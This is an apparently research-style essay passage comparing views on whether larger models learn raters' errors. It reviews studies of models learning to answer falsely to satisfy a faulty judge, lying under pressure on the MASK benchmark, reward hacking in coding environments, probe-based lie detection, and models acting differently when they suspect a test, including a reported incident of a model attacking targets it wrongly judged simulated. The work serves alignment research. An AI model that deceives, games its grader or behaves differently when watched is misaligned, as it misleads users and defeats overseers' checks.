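A larger model has learned more about the world, which helps it answer correctly, and more about people, which helps it predict their mistakes. With more feedback, people's rarer mistakes appear often enough for the model to learn them. Longer reinforcement learning gives the model more chances to find outputs that the grader wrongly rewards. Better oversight reduces the number of such outputs. The table applies each view to these four changes. Most entries are inferences from the arguments for each view, because few proponents made separate forecasts.

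| View | Larger model | More feedback | Longer reinforcement learning | Better oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists of 2021: networks report what they know | Right more often where raters are wrong | Stays honest | Stays honest | Little change |
| Shah: networks predict what people think | Follows people's opinions and ignores recording faults, up to some unknown size | The same, until recording faults are worth learning | The same | Improves along with people's opinions |
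| Christiano: predicted human answers displace honest ones | Honesty in small models may give way to human mistakes | Repeats more of people's predictable mistakes | Relies more on predicting the grader | Repeats the mistakes that remain |
| Yudkowsky: networks learn the errors in ratings | Learns errors from fewer examples | Learns rarer errors | Exploits errors more heavily | Exploits the errors that remain |
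| Mallen and Shlegeris: many motives fit | Can hold more of the motives that score well | Removes only motives that score worse | Scores converge but motives need not | The intended policy loses fewer points, so the starting point counts for more |
| Turner: reward strengthens habits | Knows more about reward without having to seek it | Strengthens a wider range of habits | Strengthens rewarded habits, whatever the model believes about its grader | Strengthens better habits |

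Better oversight is the least useful of the four for choosing between these views, since nearly all the views predict that it improves behaviour. Model size is more useful. On questions that raters get wrong, the optimists expect larger models to be right more often, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky give reasons to expect larger models to repeat the raters' error more often.

### False answers about fruit

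In *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (2023), Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues tested what models of different sizes learn from an evaluator with a systematic fault. Each question came with a short passage containing the answer. The researchers trained two judges to mark answers as true or false, one on correct labels and the other on labels that were reversed for every question about fruit. They then used the faulty judge to fine-tune language models ranging from small GPT-Neo models to GPT-3.5-Turbo, and varied the share of training questions about fruit.

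The larger models learned to satisfy the faulty judge from fewer examples of its errors. After reinforcement learning, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters satisfied that judge much better when 75% of the questions were about fruit than when 25% were. GPT-3.5-Turbo did about equally well at both levels.

Larger models were also better at confining their false answers to fruit. Hofstätter and colleagues measured this with a difference,

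T = F(fruit) − F(other subjects),

where F is the share of questions that a model answers falsely. A model that is simply bad at the task gives many false answers on both kinds of question, so its T stays near zero. One that matches the faulty judge perfectly has a T of 1.

A false answer might mean that the model had ignored the passage, so the researchers changed some passages to see whether the answers changed too. When a passage said that apples are low in potassium, the trained GPT-3.5-Turbo answered that they are high in it. When the passage said that apples are high in potassium, the model answered that they are not a good source. The model evidently read the passage and contradicted it, but the researchers report this as an anecdote and did not measure how often it happens.

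These results support the prediction that larger models learn raters' errors more easily. However, "answer falsely about fruit" is a much simpler rule than any that describes real raters, and at least a quarter of the questions in the faulty training sets were about fruit. GPT-3.5-Turbo differs from GPT-Neo in training as well as size. We also don't know whether the models had learned to predict the judge or had picked up a habit of contradicting passages about fruit.

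One result suggests that a model learned a habit rather than learning to predict the judge. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was trained only on fruit questions, and adding two correctly answered questions about other subjects to the prompt raised its truthfulness from 14.83% to 47.65%. If the model had been predicting the judge, its answers about fruit probably wouldn't have changed much. The same prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's truthfulness only from 13.32% to 26.55%, so what the larger model had learned was harder to change.

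### When oversight grows with the model

A larger model may be better at exploiting a fallible rater, but its internal activity may also be easier to read. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, measured the combined effect of these two changes in Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

In this method, a probe uses the model's internal activity to flag answers that look deceptive. An expensive, trusted labeller judges the flagged answers, and a cheap labeller who is easier to fool judges the rest. A reward model learns from both sets of judgements and then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe isn't used during reinforcement learning, which reduces the pressure on the model to produce lies that the probe can't detect.

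The researchers set the probe to flag 99% of the deceptive answers in the training data. After training, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for the smallest model and 14% for the largest. The rate also fell with size in Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters when they set the probe to catch at least 80% of lies, but the trend was noisier at lower settings.

A probe that still caught 99% of lies would let at most 1% through, so the trained models' lies were evidently harder to catch than those in the data. The trend with size is still encouraging. Larger reward models can represent a labeller's blind spots more accurately, which Christiano and Yudkowsky would worry about, and this could have reversed the trend. Here the improvement in the probes outweighed any such effect.

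The result doesn't show which policy is natural for a large model, because model size and the quality of oversight increased together. An experiment with the same models and no probe would isolate the effect of size. The lies were also easy to recognise from the text of each conversation, so another model could have caught them without a probe.

### Honesty under pressure

Published models come in a wider range of sizes, but their developers trained them in different ways. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,500 situations with an incentive to state a falsehood, such as writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. They also asked each model about the same fact in neutral terms, and counted it as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted the belief it gave in those answers. A model can therefore be wrong without lying,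 or lie about a fact it knows well.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but to lie more often under pressure (rank correlation with honesty −0.60). Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Ren and colleagues infer that better honesty scores come from how developers designed and fine-tuned the models, not from capability alone.

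Later comparisons are less consistent. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, compared the benchmark's public leaderboard with three tests of capability and found positive correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52, though the true value of the first could easily be zero. These results may differ from earlier ones partly because the post measured capability by test scores instead of computation and the leaderboard included newer models. The post also criticises the honesty score, which is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

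*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews a test of seven newer models. Most of them fit the original trend, in which honesty falls as training computation rises, but two are much more honest than that trend predicts, and those two are also among the most accurate. This makes it unlikely that greater capability forces models to be less honest under pressure.

Scores can also rise or fall between one company's models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 scored lower than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to follow a system prompt that asked for claims it had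 called false, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it identified the claims as false but treated the request as harmless.

Mythos 5.1 did better in Anthropic's automated audit, where it was somewhat more honest with users than earlier models and less often claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. So whether honesty rose or fell depends on whether obeying a request for falsehoods counts as dishonesty. In June, Anthropic had also found Claude Sonnet 5 less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models, which also gives no sign that more capable models must behave worse.

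A more basic limitation of the benchmark is that a model could get an excellent honesty score even if it had fully learned the judgement-predicting policy. Such a model always gives the answer that its raters would believe. When that answer is false, the model gives it both when asked neutrally and when pressured, so the benchmark records a mistaken belief and no lie. To detect this policy, researchers need an independent way to find out what the model knows.

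### Forecasting when cheating starts

In reinforcement learning, a cheat can stay rare for many training steps and then spread quickly, so a few short runs may not show where a long one is heading. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, without training the model in question, when this happens. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers are cheats.

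The data come from 325 training runs on programming problems, with Qwen models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In one environment, a model could write its own version of the tests, and in the other, it could memorise the examples shown in the problem. The initial rate of cheating did not determine how soon a model reached 50%, and a model that cheated more at first sometimes took much longer.

SimHack therefore simulates the course of training. For each problem it stores the probabilities S that the model will answer correctly, cheat or do something else. At each step it draws a batch of answers B from these probabilities and updates them by a rule of roughly this form:

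S(next step) ∝ α(B) × S + β(B).

The factor α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do, and β captures how success on one problem spreads to others. Deng and colleagues estimated both from ten runs of the smaller model. They then sampled the larger model before any reinforcement learning and simulated its training under eight conditions that differed in learning rate, problem order and the number of answers sampled per problem.

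The simulated onsets differed from the real ones by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. But in one of the eight conditions, both methods had an error of exactly zero. Cheating probably never took over in that condition, because when a run never reaches 50%, its last step is counted as its onset. Without that condition, the simulation's average error is 12.9%. SimHack also ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real onsets.

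The predictions carried over from one size to another, but the second model was only about seven times as large as the first, and the largest models are hundreds of times larger. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend. Because SimHack predicts only how often a model cheats, it can't distinguish a model that has learned a trick from one that has begun to aim at reward.

The study also shows that the length of reinforcement learning alone is a poor guide to when cheating begins. Sampling more answers per problem made cheating begin earlier, and so did starting with the easy problems, possibly because correct answers to the hard ones are too rare to compete with cheating later. Four problem orderings designed with the simulator's help delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. A comparison of short and long training therefore has to keep the order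 of the problems and the number of samples per problem fixed.

### A decisive experiment

No study has yet varied model size, training length and the rate of learnable errors together while measuring behaviour where the policies disagree. The summariser from the first section can illustrate such a study. Its raters skip appendices, and its faulty form rewards any summary over 100 words. The researchers know about both faults, so they have the correct answers even though the raters don't.

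Researchers could train models of four sizes, with 0%, 0.2%, 2% or 20% of the training reports affected by each fault, and use five random seeds for every combination. Testing each of these 80 runs at three points in training would give 240 models to compare. The learning rate should stay constant, because if it shrinks towards the end of each run, a model halfway through a long run will differ from one that has finished a short run. Raters must also miss more than half of the appendix findings, so that leaving them out earns a model more reward.

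The next table shows how each policy would behave in four tests. It assumes that the bundle of rules of thumb includes leaving out appendices and padding summaries wherever that form is used.

| Test | Intended | Judgement-predicting | Label-predicting | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual raters, finding in the appendix | Includes it | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Faulty form | Short summary | Short summary | Padded summary | Padded summary |
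| Same form after a repair that the model knows about | Short summary | Short summary | Short summary | Padded summary |
| New raters who read appendices but skip footnotes, with a finding in each | Includes both | Includes only the appendix finding | Includes only the appendix finding | Includes only the footnote finding |

The last two tests matter most because they distinguish a model that predicts the grader from one that follows a habit. Researchers could tell the model about the new raters or the repair through invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. They would also need to train a copy of each model on correct ratings. If the copy can't locate the finding in the appendix either, the finding's absence from the original model's summary isn't evidence about that model's policy.

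Two thresholds could summarize the results. One is the amount of feedback at which a model starts to repeat the raters' mistakes in more than half of the disputed cases, and the other is the corresponding amount for the form's fault. The experiment would measure how both change as models grow. The planted faults should be about equally hard to learn, since otherwise the thresholds might differ only because one fault is simpler. Researchers could check the faults' difficulty by training small networks on each one alone.

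Each view would then be open to refutation:

- The optimists would be wrong if larger models left out the appendix finding more often, and followed what they were told about new raters, while copies trained on correct ratings included it.
- Shah's prediction would fail if models of practical size learned the form's fault about as early as the raters' mistakes, and stopped padding when they heard of the repair. It would also fail, more happily, if they included the finding whatever the raters thought.
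- It would count against Christiano's view if models learned to omit appendices but kept the footnote finding that new raters would miss. They would then have learned a narrow exception to honesty and no general model of the raters.
- Yudkowsky's argument would lose force if neither error ever became worth learning, even for large models with plenty of feedback.
- A growing response to news about the grader as reinforcement learning continues would count against Turner's view, and o3's checkpoints already point that way.
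- Mallen and Shlegeris's view needs a further test, in which the model believes that nobody will score its summary. If models with different starting characters and equal rewards all behaved alike there, the starting point would matter less than they think.

Cost limits the scale of such an experiment. In Deng and colleagues' environments, one run of the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 hours on one A100 chip, so 20 runs would take about 980 hours. If computing time rose in proportion to model size, 20 runs of a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 98,000 hours. A large developer could afford that, but most academic groups probably could not.

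The design would also test Shah's original claim only to a limited extent, because that claim was about a recording process far more complex than a form with a 100-word threshold. Including a more complicated recording fault would help, but it would require more runs.

### Suspicious models, broken trends and answers nobody can check

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) deals with this problem in agents. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

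Models' suspicion that they are being tested can create a false trend. Suppose every model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If small models suspect a test 10% of the time and large ones 90%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 18.2% to 3.8%, although large models behave no better than small ones in either situation.

A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results that come closer to showing models acting on it. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an audit, it linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the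 model's behaviour, or in which direction.

One reply is to treat bad behaviour as evidence even if the model thought nobody could get hurt, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Discounting every attack that came with reasoning about simulated targets would have hidden a real danger. The recommendation helps only with bad behaviour, because good behaviour remains hard to interpret when a model suspects that its situation is simulated.

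The summariser experiment is partly protected against models behaving differently because they suspect a test. Its test cases look like ordinary work, and its smaller models would probably be less aware of testing. Even a model that suspects a test has to guess whether the tester wants the finding or the summary that raters prefer. Researchers could also compare results between cases where internal probes detect suspicion and cases where they don't, though the probes may miss some of it.

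Trends can also reverse. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often. Ren and colleagues note that even larger models then did better, contrary to what someone extrapolating the early results would have expected. The trend in the summariser experiment could also reverse, since singular learning theory predicts abrupt changes of policy, and a model can scheme only if it understands its training.

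Testing more model sizes would make a reversal easier to notice but couldn't rule out one beyond the largest size tested. The best protection is to write down a forecast for the next size before training it. SimHack's forecasts for the larger Qwen model are a small example of this. If such forecasts were correct at several sizes in a row, that would justify some confidence about the next one, and a failed forecast would show roughly where the old trend stopped.

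It is harder to know whether results carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. The planted errors concern facts written in a document, which a model can easily put into words, so the experiment barely tests Christiano's worry that translating a model's knowledge may become too complex. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the share of the gap that students recovered varied greatly even among tasks whose answers the researchers knew.

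Hollinsworth and colleagues found similar trouble when they applied their lie-detection probes to new data. They set each probe to catch 90% of lies. A probe trained on the same kind of conversation it was tested on wrongly flagged 1.9% of a Qwen model's honest answers, compared with 67% for one trained on examples from the MASK benchmark and 43% for one trained on a dataset called TrueFalseFacts. For a Llama model the three figures were 0.3%, 3.7% and 14%, so the amount of transfer also differed between model families.

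Researchers can measure part of this problem by training a model on one subject, forecasting its behaviour on a second, and only then looking at the answer key for the second. They could also give raters less and less of each report, to see whether results from slightly ignorant raters predict results from very ignorant ones. If such forecasts fail on subjects with an answer key, developers should not rely on them for subjects without one. Even if they succeed, some extrapolation remains, because the experiments only cover subjects that somebody understands.
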